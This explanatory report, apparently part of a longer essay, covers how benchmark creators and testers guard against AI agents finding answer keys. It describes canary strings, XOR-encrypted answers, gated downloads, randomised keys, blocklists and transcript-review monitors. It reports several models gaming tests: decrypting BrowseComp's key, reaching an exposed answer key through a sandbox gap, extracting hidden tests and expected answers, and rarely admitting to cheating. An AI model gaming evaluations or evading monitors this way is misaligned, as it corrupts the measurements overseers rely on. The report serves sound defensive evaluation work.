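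Limits on submissions also help, and competition organisers often go further by dividing the hidden tasks into two parts. Entrants see their scores on one part during the contest, and the organisers use the other for the final ranking, so a team that has tuned its system to the visible scores gains little. Some organisers also conceal the size of the hidden set and how it is divided. In *Test set size and final submission selection*, Adilours asked the host of a competition on the website DrivenData for these details, and the host declined to give them.

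Another defence is to reveal less with each submission. In 2015, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. The entrant therefore can't tell which small changes helped.

None of these defences can show where an answer came from. GAIA's entrants don't have to submit their agents' reasoning, so the maintainers may have no transcript to check.

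The hardest objection to answer is that new questions take a lot of money and work to produce. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes to attract questions. Scale had to negotiate with 18 start-ups to obtain code that wasn't already public. *LiveBrowseComp* kept a question only if three people had each tried for 30 minutes without solving it. That took at least 500 hours for the 335 questions that survived, before counting the writing, the fact-checking and the rejected questions. Creators must repeat much of this work whenever they replace a set.

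Creators can save money by making the private set smaller, but this makes it much less useful for detecting inflated scores. They can save more by reusing the set for longer, but this gives developers more time to collect the questions and entrants more chances to tune their systems to the scores. A creator with a limited budget may do better to write one large pool of tasks, divide it at random, and publish the private part on a fixed date.

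## The case for publishing with canary strings, encryption or gated downloads

Some creators want outsiders to have the answers but don't want crawlers or search engines to pick them up. They publish the whole benchmark, but add a canary string, encrypt it or put it behind a login. With a little effort, anyone can still rerun the test, rescore responses and dispute wrong answers, and the creators don't have to run a scoring server.

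Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) explained the reasoning for this policy in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*. They thought hidden answer keys were too much work for most creators and too easy to bypass. Across five randomly chosen leaderboards with hidden answers, they found that an average of 4.2 models per benchmark had used the development questions without ever submitting to the leaderboard.

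"Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text" recommends that benchmark creators encrypt test data before uploading it, under a licence that forbids people to share adapted versions. It also recommends that they refuse to test a model if its owner may train on what users send it. Finally, it advises them to avoid questions whose solutions are already on the web, and to publish the source page of any question taken from the web so that others can judge the risk that a model has seen the solution.

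Jacovi and colleagues assume "sincere actors", meaning that developers and evaluators all want clean test data, and that leaks happen because crawlers collect everything they can reach. If so, a light safeguard is enough. They left defences against deliberate cheating to other researchers.

Some of this advice has since been followed. In 2023 they noted that Hugging Face offered gated repositories, but that creators weren't using them to protect test data. GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam now use them for this. At the time, OpenAI had only just begun to promise that it wouldn't train on certain data from business users. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of questions about computer architecture, uses a language model as a grader, which has to see the correct answers. It therefore requires users to run the grader on their own machines or through a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives.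 The double-blind trial that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, on a Gemini Flash Lite model, goes further by hiding the questions from the company itself.

More importantly, the system taking the test can now search for the solution file, and no licence binds it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, group leaks by the remedy each one defeats. They treat answers that a model acquires during a run as a separate class, because no remedy aimed at training data prevents such leaks. Whether a run is clean depends on what the model could access at the time, so a benchmark's creators can't guarantee a clean run in advance. A safeguard that works well against crawlers can therefore work badly against agents.

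### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that creators put in every file of a benchmark. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to 2018 research on testing whether a model had trained on a particular document. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, made it popular by putting a random identifier in each task.

A canary string is easy to make because a program can pick the characters at random. A standard identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits has more than 10^36 possible values, so it will practically never turn up by chance. Any page that contains it therefore either comes from the benchmark or quotes the string. Creators usually add an instruction in words. The canary in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics calculations, consists of the benchmark's name, a run of hexadecimal digits and the words "do-not-train".

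A developer who respects the canary searches every document for the string before training and drops the ones that contain it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes such a filter. The filter sometimes drops a whole collection of associated documents, which helps if only one file in a folder contains the string. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many creators include BIG-bench's string in their own. A developer who filters for BIG-bench's string will then exclude their benchmarks too, even without having heard of them.

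Besides using canaries, Anthropic removed documents from its training data if they contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, or if their 20-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) overlapped with a benchmark's by more than 40%. Some material still got through. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction. Its working led to 27903/32768, which gives 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

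A canary filter can catch a rephrased question on a forum only if the person who posted it included the string. Anthropic has asked creators to attach canaries to their benchmarks and users to attach them to models' responses, but the second request depends on many people complying.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Google chooses not to filter on canaries and searches for the text of benchmarks instead. The post considers this weaker, because Google has to think of a benchmark before it can exclude it. In a reply, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini calls it stronger, because it also catches copies and discussions of the questions that carry no canary. A canary filter would still catch an obscure benchmark that has BIG-bench's marker but that Google didn't think to search for, so it makes sense to use both, as the person who replied would prefer.

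#### Asking a model to recite the string

Outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data, but they can ask a model for the canary and compare its answer with the real string. The model must have no web access, or it may look the string up. Someone who tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had to switch to another website because Meta's assistant ran a search. On the second site, the model gave the correct BIG-bench canary after three short questions.

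GPT-4 is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and the company left the benchmark out of its results. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which GPT-4-base, the model before it was trained as an assistant, recited the canary and large portions of the code for four of the 19 benchmark tasks tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recited the canary too. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude 3 Opus and two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also did so.

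Gemini's result is unsurprising, since Google doesn't filter on the canary string. Claude Opus 4.5's result is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it does filter on the string. According to the system card, unusual formatting can hide a document from the filters. That may have happened here, but nobody outside the company can tell.

If a model recites the canary without web access, the string was almost certainly in its training data, because the chance of guessing it is negligible. That doesn't prove that the model trained on the benchmark's tasks. People discussing BIG-bench were meant to include the string too, so a model can learn it from a blog post that contains no tasks. Other benchmarks also reuse the string, so a recitation doesn't identify the benchmark. For GPT-4, the evidence about the tasks themselves is OpenAI's disclosure and the recited code, but neither these nor the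 canary shows how much any score rose.

A model that doesn't produce the canary string may still have trained on the benchmark. The string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it, or the copy of the benchmark used in training may have lacked it. The model may also have memorised the string but respond with a denial until the prompt is reworded.

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure how likely it is to produce the canary string, even if it never outputs it. But the result can depend on the method. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to memorise artificial canaries, then trained it further on unrelated data. They tracked its average confidence over the first 20 tokens of each response, which included a fixed introduction but left out the last four of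 the canary's 13 secret tokens.

In one experiment, that average hardly moved even though the model's success at reciting the canaries fell from 100% to 88%, because the damage was at the very end of the string, which the measure didn't cover. In another, the average did move, but about 99% of the change came from the introduction, and the model still recited every canary. Fan and colleagues advise testers to measure the whole secret part, ask for the string at least four times, and compare it with decoys, which are false strings in the same format. If the model is equally confident about a decoy, it has learnt what canaries look like in general. The experiments cover one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

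Creators can also use canaries to tell which part of a benchmark has leaked. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, puts a canary string on every private item and no public ones. If a model outputs the string and its developer never had access to the private items, the creators suspect a leak. They use the public items to measure how often their detector raises a false alarm.

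This design is flawed because the creators also published the string in their public code repository, where a model could have learnt it without seeing any private items. They could have kept the string secret and published only its hash, which would still let them prove later that they had chosen the string in advance.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the main limit of all canaries is that they do not stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

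#### Canaries and search

A canary gives no protection against an agent that searches the web. Search engines don't generally remove pages that contain a canary, and an agent that opens such a page can read the answer. The canary may even help an agent that suspects its question comes from a benchmark. The agent can search for a known canary, or for "canary" with a few words of the question, and the results will be mostly benchmark files and discussions of them.

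Evaluators can also search for the canary in the text that an agent retrieved. If it appears, the agent has almost certainly opened something connected with the benchmark, and a person should read that transcript. A search tool could discard any page with a known canary before the agent sees it. Neither method works on a copy whose uploader left the string out, so finding no canary shows only that the agent didn't open a marked copy.

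### Encrypted answer files

Encryption scrambles a file so that it can't be read without a key. The owner normally keeps the key secret, but Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting it next to the file. They call it a "public key" because anyone can read it. This differs from public-key cryptography, which also depends on a second key that stays secret. Their simplest version is a password-protected zip archive with a note that gives the password.

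OpenAI's BrowseComp works similarly. Its creators encrypted the answers with a method called XOR and left the key in the benchmark's public source code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

XOR compares the text and the key bit by bit. It writes 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. Suppose the answer is the digit "7" and the key is the letter "Z":

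| | Bits | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 00110111 | 7 |
| Key | 01011010 | Z |
| Encrypted answer | 01101101 | m |

The published file contains "m". Anyone who applies the same key to "m" gets "7" back. A longer answer needs a longer key, or one that repeats, but the procedure is the same and takes a few lines of code.

Encrypting the solutions is enough to defeat a crawler, even when the decryption instructions are public, because a crawler stores the text it downloads and doesn't usually follow instructions on one page to decode a file on another. If the encrypted file does end up in training data, the model learns nothing useful from it. Search engines index words, so if the questions are encrypted too, the file won't turn up when an agent searches for the wording of its task. Jacovi and colleagues warn against merely compressing the file, because some crawlers unpack ordinary archives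 automatically.

The scheme keeps people from seeing the answers by accident, much like a puzzle book that prints its answers upside down. It was never meant to stop a determined reader. Researchers need to read the answers to grade responses, so the creators have to make decryption easy. An agent that can browse and run code can follow the same instructions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in two of its BrowseComp runs. It first has to work out which benchmark it is taking, then find the file and the key. These steps take time, but the agent doesn't have to break the encryption.

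Encryption also fails if somebody posts a readable copy. Creators do this themselves when they print sample questions in a paper or let a dataset website display the first few rows. Jacovi and colleagues suggest showing only examples that creators are willing to lose as test questions. They also want researchers to protect the worked examples in their prompts, because other researchers copy these into new papers and spread them across the web.

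The recommended licence has a "no derivatives" clause, which is supposed to stop people from reposting the data without its encryption, but it isn't clear that it would. The licence that Jacovi and colleagues give as an example, CC BY-ND 4.0, lets people make the technical changes needed to use a work in another format, and decrypting a file might count as such a change. A plain condition such as "do not post this data unencrypted" would be safer. Under the clause, an outsider who finds 20 wrong answers would also need permission to publish a corrected version of the benchmark.

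Encryption can also protect solutions on the computer that runs the test. *QuArch*'s software keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory, so an agent that lists the files in its working folder won't find a readable answer key. The protection is weaker if the agent can read the software's code and find the decryption key there.

Creators can't withdraw a readable copy once it is online. *MedPhysBench* prepares for this by generating its 1,200 test items from a secret 32-byte key. If the items leak, the creators choose a new key and the same program produces a new set with different numbers. An agent that finds the leaked items could still learn the method, but copying an old answer would usually give the wrong number. This approach only works for tasks that a program can write and solve.

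### Gated downloads

Gated access requires people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading the files. On Hugging Face, a user logs in, reads the creators' terms and agrees to share a username and email address with them. The creators can approve everyone automatically or check each request by hand.

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, uses both encryption and a gated download. Its creators offer the questions in a password-protected archive, with the password in the accompanying instructions. They also host the questions on Hugging Face, where users must agree not to reveal examples online in plain text or images. Without these terms, many honest users might not think to avoid posting them.

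A gated download keeps out more crawlers, search engines and agents than encryption whose key is public, because most of them have no account. Login requirements blocked some of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to reach BrowseComp's answers. But evaluators have to get through the gate too, and if they leave their access token (a password for programs) on the agent's machine, the agent can use it to download the same file. Evaluators should download the benchmark and remove the token before the run starts.

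The gate also has no effect on copies, as Jacovi and colleagues noted in 2023 and as the open copies of Humanity's Last Exam later showed. The creators may have a list of everyone who accepted the terms, but they can't tell from it who uploaded a copy. They could trace a leak to one account by giving each user a slightly different file, for example with a different canary, but a user who noticed the canary could delete it.

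People with legitimate access can also train on a benchmark by accident. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that GPQA's test questions got into the training data of their model, Soofi S. The team left GPQA out of the model's average scores. The dataset had only one part, labeled "train", and a correct label would probably have prevented the mistake. Creators who worry about determined cheats can easily overlook accidents like this.

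Transcripts can also leak benchmark questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that tested small language models on a gated benchmark. The team tried to keep the questions out of its records by storing only a hash of each prompt. Before releasing the records, it searched them for sequences of words from the benchmark and found 5,669 matches in 198 files, and 20,376 matches in the full set of raw files.

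The transcripts contained the benchmark's questions because language models often begin work on a problem by restating it, and the team had saved everything the models wrote. Deleting the prompts therefore doesn't make a transcript safe to publish. The team released the derived results openly and gated the raw responses under the same terms as the benchmark.

That solution works well for any gated benchmark, but it slows checking because outsiders have to accept a second set of conditions to get the transcripts. Gates also stop legitimate automated tools from downloading a benchmark, and a creator who approves requests by hand may stop replying after a few years. Encryption with a published key probably fits NeurIPS's rules better than a gate, because everyone can still read the files.

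*QuArch* combines a gate, conditions of use and encrypted solutions, but it also keeps a representative set of questions private. Researchers must submit their models for testing on this set to appear on the leaderboard. This gives *QuArch* some of the openness of a public benchmark, but its leaderboard has the drawbacks of a private one.

### Randomised answers

Canary strings, encryption and gated downloads all become useless once an agent has a readable copy without the canary string. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida et al., 2025) proposes changing the answer key so that copying from it shows up in the score.

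Benchmark creators can partly hide a task's original answer by changing the task so that it has several correct answers, then publishing only one of them, chosen at random. Suppose the original question is "What is 7 × 8?" The creators change it to "Work out 7 × 8, then add either 1 or 2, choosing at random." Both 57 and 58 are now correct, so the creators toss a coin and put 58 in the answer key. Someone who sees only the key can't tell whether the product is 56 or 57.

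The grader accepts only the published answer. An agent that can multiply perfectly will pick 57 or 58, and has a 50% chance of matching the coin toss. Always adding 2, or using any other guessing strategy, doesn't improve the odds, because the creators tossed a separate coin for each task. Over many tasks, an honest agent that solves everything will score close to 50%, while an agent that copies the key can score 100%.

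An agent that scores well above 50% has therefore probably seen the key. Suppose it matches 62 of 100 answers. For a perfect honest agent, the number of matches behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin:

expected matches = 100 × 0.5 = 50

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

The score is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected value. The chance of getting 62 or more heads in 100 flips is about 1.05%, and an honest agent that makes mistakes is even less likely to score this high. So 62 is good evidence of a leak, although a cautious evaluator would check the transcripts before accusing anyone.

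More tasks make the test more sensitive. With 1,000 tasks, an honest and perfect agent has about a 0.6% chance of scoring 54% or higher. Evaluators who test many agents need a stricter threshold, because if 20 honest and perfect agents each take the 100-task test, the chance that at least one of them scores 62 or higher is about 19%.

The method has an important advantage over a canary because it works however the answers reached the agent. Whether the model memorised the key in training, found a copy on Hugging Face or decrypted the file itself, its responses agree with the coin tosses more often than they should. Anyone can run the check from the scores alone, without seeing transcripts or training data, but the scores don't show which route the agent used.

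The test is poor at catching weak agents. Let a be the share of tasks that an agent can solve honestly, and f the share for which it copies the published answer. If its wrong answers never match the key by luck:

expected score = (1 − f) × a / 2 + f

An agent that solves 60% of tasks has an expected score of 30% without copying. It would have to copy almost 29% of the answers to bring its expected score to 50%, and more to raise suspicion. A perfect agent's expected score is already 50%, so copying any answers pushes it over the limit. The method is therefore least sensitive to copying by weaker agents, which may also copy more often because they get stuck more.

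Randomising the benchmark also makes honest comparisons less precise. Evaluators can estimate an agent's real accuracy by doubling its score, but this also doubles the random error. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks and another solves 70%. On the randomised benchmark they score about 40% and 35%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. The creators would need about five times as many tasks to distinguish the two agents equally well, which would be a lot of extra work for a benchmark whose questions take as much effort to create as those of *LiveBrowseComp*.

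Creators can adjust this trade-off by changing the number of correct answers. With four per task, the limit falls to 25% and copying is easier to detect, but honest scores are even less informative. They could also randomise only some of the tasks and use the rest for the ranking. An agent that found the whole key would still be detectable from its score on the randomised tasks.

Some agents may forget the extra instruction to add 1 or 2, and lose points for a mistake unrelated to the skill being tested. Creators can check for this by comparing scores on a sample of tasks with and without the instruction.

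A careful cheat can avoid detection. Someone who knows how the benchmark works could copy answers until the score reached 48% and then stop, which would look like an honest and nearly perfect result. An agent could also use the published 58 to narrow the product down to 56 or 57, work out which is right, and then make its own random choice. Ishida and colleagues' method is good at exposing undisguised copying, but it shares some of the "sincere actors" assumption.

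It also detects only copying from the benchmark's own key. If an old blog post contains the solution to a hacking challenge, an agent that finds the post learns the true answer but still has to guess the coin toss, so its score stays below the limit even though it didn't solve the challenge. The method doesn't suit most coding benchmarks either, because their graders run tests that accept any correct program.

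Creators also cannot publish full worked solutions alongside a randomised key, since these would reveal the true answers. Outsiders would see 58 without the steps that lead to it. If the key said 60, they could still report an error, because only 57 and 58 are valid. But they might miss a smaller mistake. If the creators wrongly believed that 7 × 8 was 57, they would accept 58 or 59, and a published 58 would look normal.

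## The case for publishing and controlling the test run

If testers keep agents away from published answers during the test, creators can release everything that outsiders need.

The best argument for this policy is that testers can block answers that creators don't control, such as the write-ups for Cybench and the official bug fixes for SWE-bench Verified. Disconnecting the agent from the internet blocks all of these at once, along with any copies of the benchmark that other people have uploaded.

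Because no single measure is reliable, Han and colleagues at Scale AI recommend a "Swiss cheese model", which layers several imperfect safeguards so that an answer has to get past all of them. They want testers to filter searches, inspect what agents retrieved, and report how they did both. Wang and colleagues want all agents to search the same closed set of sources, but they also ask benchmark creators to gate their files.

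### Blocklists and offline tests

A blocklist is a list of web addresses or search terms that an agent may not use. The search tool drops matching results before the agent sees them, or the network blocks the connection. This takes little effort and leaves the rest of the web available.

The main weakness of a blocklist is that the tester has to know where the answers are. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell much less than when they turned off search. They inferred that much of the useful evidence, and perhaps more leaked answers, was on other sites. A longer blocklist catches more copies of the answers but also removes more legitimate sources. Hugging Face, for example, hosts documentation that an agent might need for a question about AI models.

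Han and colleagues also tried hiding every page dated on or after the day the benchmark was released. A date filter can remove copies that nobody has found yet, but it doesn't suit questions about recent events, such as those in *LiveBrowseComp*. It also depends on websites dating their pages, and it doesn't remove solutions older than the benchmark, as many hacking write-ups are.

Testers can publish their blocklists so others can repeat the run and point out missing sites. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the blocklist the company used for Humanity's Last Exam.

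Cutting off the internet is more thorough. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. It used to allow access so that agents could install the software packages that tasks needed, but some agents used the connection to read newer versions of the code. Without a connection, the tester has to put every necessary package into the environment beforehand.

For cybersecurity tests, CAISI lets agents install packages and visit only the websites on an allowlist. In its transcripts, agents used the web legitimately, for example to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers for a cryptography problem. People doing this work can look such things up, so an agent that can't may score below what it could do in practice.

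These restrictions work only if the tester sets them up correctly. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a 2026 test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in which an allowlist meant for package maintenance left the benchmark's answer key reachable. In some of Anthropic's tests, models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Testers should therefore try the forbidden addresses themselves before starting a run.

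### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

An offline test can't measure how well an agent does research on the web. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 questions adapted from BrowseComp. The model answered 42 correctly without any tools and 68 with search. The offline score is a useful baseline for showing that search added 32.5 percentage points. But it mostly measures what the model already knew, so a tester who reported it alone might rank a knowledgeable model that searches badly above a less knowledgeable one that searches well.

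An agent can search a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses 100,195 saved web pages. The agent still writes queries, reads results and decides what to look for next, but its search tool covers only those pages.

To build the collection, the team gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer the question. The search would have been too easy without misleading pages, so the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google, and saved the results. On average, each question has about 6 pages of evidence and 76 misleading pages.

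This control also makes results easier to repeat and interpret, because a commercial search engine can change its results at any time. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same questions and pages with two search tools. It answered 55.9% of the questions with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a search model that compares the meaning of texts. If two companies tested their agents on the live web with different search engines, readers could easily mistake a 14-point gap like this for a difference between the agents.

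But the new benchmark includes only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The team dropped the others mostly because o3 gave no usable evidence, the pages couldn't be saved or the students couldn't confirm every clue. The remaining questions may therefore be easier to research than the original set.

The collection is also small, and the team chose its pages to match the questions. An agent that does well on it may struggle on the open web, where most pages have nothing to do with the task. To address this, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used 553 million documents that others had assembled for training language models, about 5,500 times as many as in *BrowseComp-Plus*. But these documents often lacked some of the necessary evidence, so they could keep only 80 of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions and had to change 43 of those. A collection that is more like the web may therefore support far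 fewer questions.

A closed collection can still contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when the agent attempted 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, the leakage rate was 78%. A tester therefore has to check the collection against each benchmark and decide whether reading the article behind a question is cheating or good research.

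Fixed collections also become outdated. They can't show whether an agent finds this week's news, and an answer that was right when the team saved the pages may now be wrong.

### Rules and transcript review

Testers can also tell the agent what it may not do. This takes almost no effort, but the wording has to be precise. CAISI found that its prompt for Cybench had never told agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Its prompt for CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a known software flaw, was too strict. It banned looking up any further details of the flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download the program's source code and study it, as human researchers do. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up detailed analyses or attack code.

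A model can still break a rule it is given. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that every model it analysed sometimes attempted to cheat, and it counts breaking explicit rules as cheating. An unenforced rule also gives an advantage to models that ignore it, so the tester has to check the transcripts for violations.

AISI has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. This is hard to do on a large scale. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 3,600 hours to read the 21,730 runs that Kapoor and colleagues released.

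Language models can do much of the reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how several models review each transcript. The models receive the agent's score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10 and lists the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports cases with an average of at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

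CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but may never learn about cases the reviewers missed. Even a good reviewer misses some cases. When Wang and colleagues compared their automatic detector with human judgments on one medical benchmark, it caught 83% of the leaked answers with no false alarms, though that figure seems to be based on only about a dozen leaks. On a larger benchmark, about 5% of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

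Evaluators need to check an agent's actions because they can't rely on it to report its own cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating attempts, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. But AISI's monitor may also miss cases, and AISI warns that its methods may work less well as models improve. The extra checking also delays AISI's results.

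Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders repeat the review, perhaps years later with a better detector. To limit the risk of spreading the answers, CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. But some testers have little to publish, because commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses. Wang and colleagues want companies to provide the search queries and intermediate evidence too. Han and colleagues would accept shortened transcripts from companies that want to protect their technology, though outsiders would then have to trust the company not to cut the incriminating parts.

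### Scoring a run in which the agent found the answer

Once a reviewer has confirmed that an agent found an answer, the tester has to decide how to score the task. Suppose an agent takes 100 tasks, finds the answers to 10 of them and submits all 10. It solves 54 of the other 90 by itself. The tester then blocks the pages that contained the answers and reruns the 10 tasks, and the agent solves 3. The tester could report any of four scores:

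| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the found answers as correct | (54 + 10) / 100 | 64% |
| Drop the 10 tasks | 54 / 90 | 60% |
| Rerun the 10 tasks with the pages blocked | (54 + 3) / 100 | 57% |
| Mark the 10 tasks as failed | 54 / 100 | 54% |

How the tester scores these tasks can change a ranking. For example, a rival agent that never opens a leaked page might solve 58 of the 100 tasks, including 4 of the 10 whose answers the first agent found. The rival loses if the tester counts the found answers, but wins if the tester reruns those tasks or marks them as failed. If the tester drops the 10 tasks for both, the agents tie at 54 out of 90.

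Rerunning the test gives the best estimate of what the agent can do unaided. It takes more time, since a single run can last hours and the tester has to review the new transcripts in case the agent found another copy of the solution.

Marking the tasks as failed is cheaper and gives developers a reason to train models not to copy. But it understates the agent's ability, because the agent could have solved 3 of the 10 without copying, and it is unfair if the prompt didn't forbid looking up answers. It also depends on good detection. A reviewer who catches 83% of copied answers would miss about 2 of the 10, so the reported score would be 56% instead of 54%.

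Dropping the tasks is reasonable if they are few and typical of the benchmark. In the example, the agent solved 30% of them unaided and 60% of the others, so they are harder than average and dropping them makes the agent look better than it is. CAISI suggests discarding such runs when rule-breaking is rare and automatically scoring them as failures when it is common.

Counting answers that an agent found by searching makes sense only if finding existing solutions is part of the job. An employer who just wants a bug fixed may be happy for an agent to find the official fix. But the score is then weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

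Testers don't agree on how to handle copied answers, and even one company may use two methods. On BrowseComp, Anthropic marked copied answers as wrong for a single agent but reran the affected questions for a team of agents.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this choice. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result under two other rules:

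| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as failed | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successful | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the invented example, the score could move by at most 10 points, because the agent had found answers to only 10% of the tasks. A time horizon can move much further. METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond any task METR tested. A few disputed successes on long tasks can therefore add hundreds of hours to the estimate.

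Dropping the attempts didn't help, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

The model cheated mainly by means other than searching the web. METR's examples include obtaining information about hidden tests and extracting source code that contained the expected answer. A blocklist wouldn't have prevented either. METR also thinks the prompt and task wording affect how often models cheat, so another tester could get a different estimate even with the same scoring rule.

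### Relying on every tester

The main objection to this policy is that every tester has to do all this well. A creator has to hide an answer key only once, whereas testers have to control every run. If 20 teams test their agents, and each has a 90% chance of controlling its runs properly, the chance that all 20 do so is 12%. Readers can't tell from the scores which ones to distrust.

Even experienced testers have made mistakes or used different settings without realising it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. CAISI learned this from the other testers' transcripts, because it couldn't find a clear recommendation in the benchmark's documentation. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

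It isn't always clear who is responsible, either. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the testing company described the open connection as a leak in its test environment, which it had built with AISI's Inspect software. AISI held the software's users responsible.

Developers who test their own models also have a reason not to search thoroughly for copying. Outside testers are more independent, but may still need the developer's cooperation. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

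Creators can reduce these problems by publishing exact instructions for running the test. CAISI recommends that they specify whether agents may use the internet and what rules the prompt should contain, and that they let others suggest changes when they find a loophole. Creators could also choose the scoring rule and refuse to list results without transcripts. Shared tools would help smaller teams. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a guide to transcript review, written with AISI and other evaluators, and Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reviewing transcripts.

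A leaderboard can avoid differences between testers by having one organisation run every agent, so the objection is much weaker for such a leaderboard than for scores that developers announce themselves. It is also weaker for benchmarks like Cybench, where testers have to control the run whatever the creators do. But if the creators wrote new questions whose answers exist nowhere else, hiding the key takes far less work than controlling the run.

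## How often agents find answers to question-answering benchmarks, and what it does to scores

Keeping solutions secret has substantial drawbacks for benchmark creators and outsiders, so the case for it depends partly on how much public answers inflate scores. Four teams have measured this for question-answering benchmarks since 2025. The answers that agents found raised scores by less than one percentage point in most tests and by about five points in the worst cases.

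### How often agents find an answer

In mid-2025, Han and colleagues gave three of Perplexity's search agents all the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions). They ran each of GPQA's 448 questions four times. A script then checked the URL of every web page the agents retrieved, and recorded a leak if the URL contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

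| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The study sums this up as about 3% of questions, which fits Humanity's Last Exam but is too high for SimpleQA.

The script checked only the addresses of Hugging Face pages, not their contents, so it couldn't determine whether a page contained the answer to the question. For Humanity's Last Exam it searched for the letters "hle", so a dataset with "athlete" in its address would have counted as a leak. But it excluded all other websites, and any copy whose address left out the benchmark's name, so it probably missed more leaks than it wrongly reported.

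Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that several of the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, the low retrieval rates came from a technical limitation that an update could remove.

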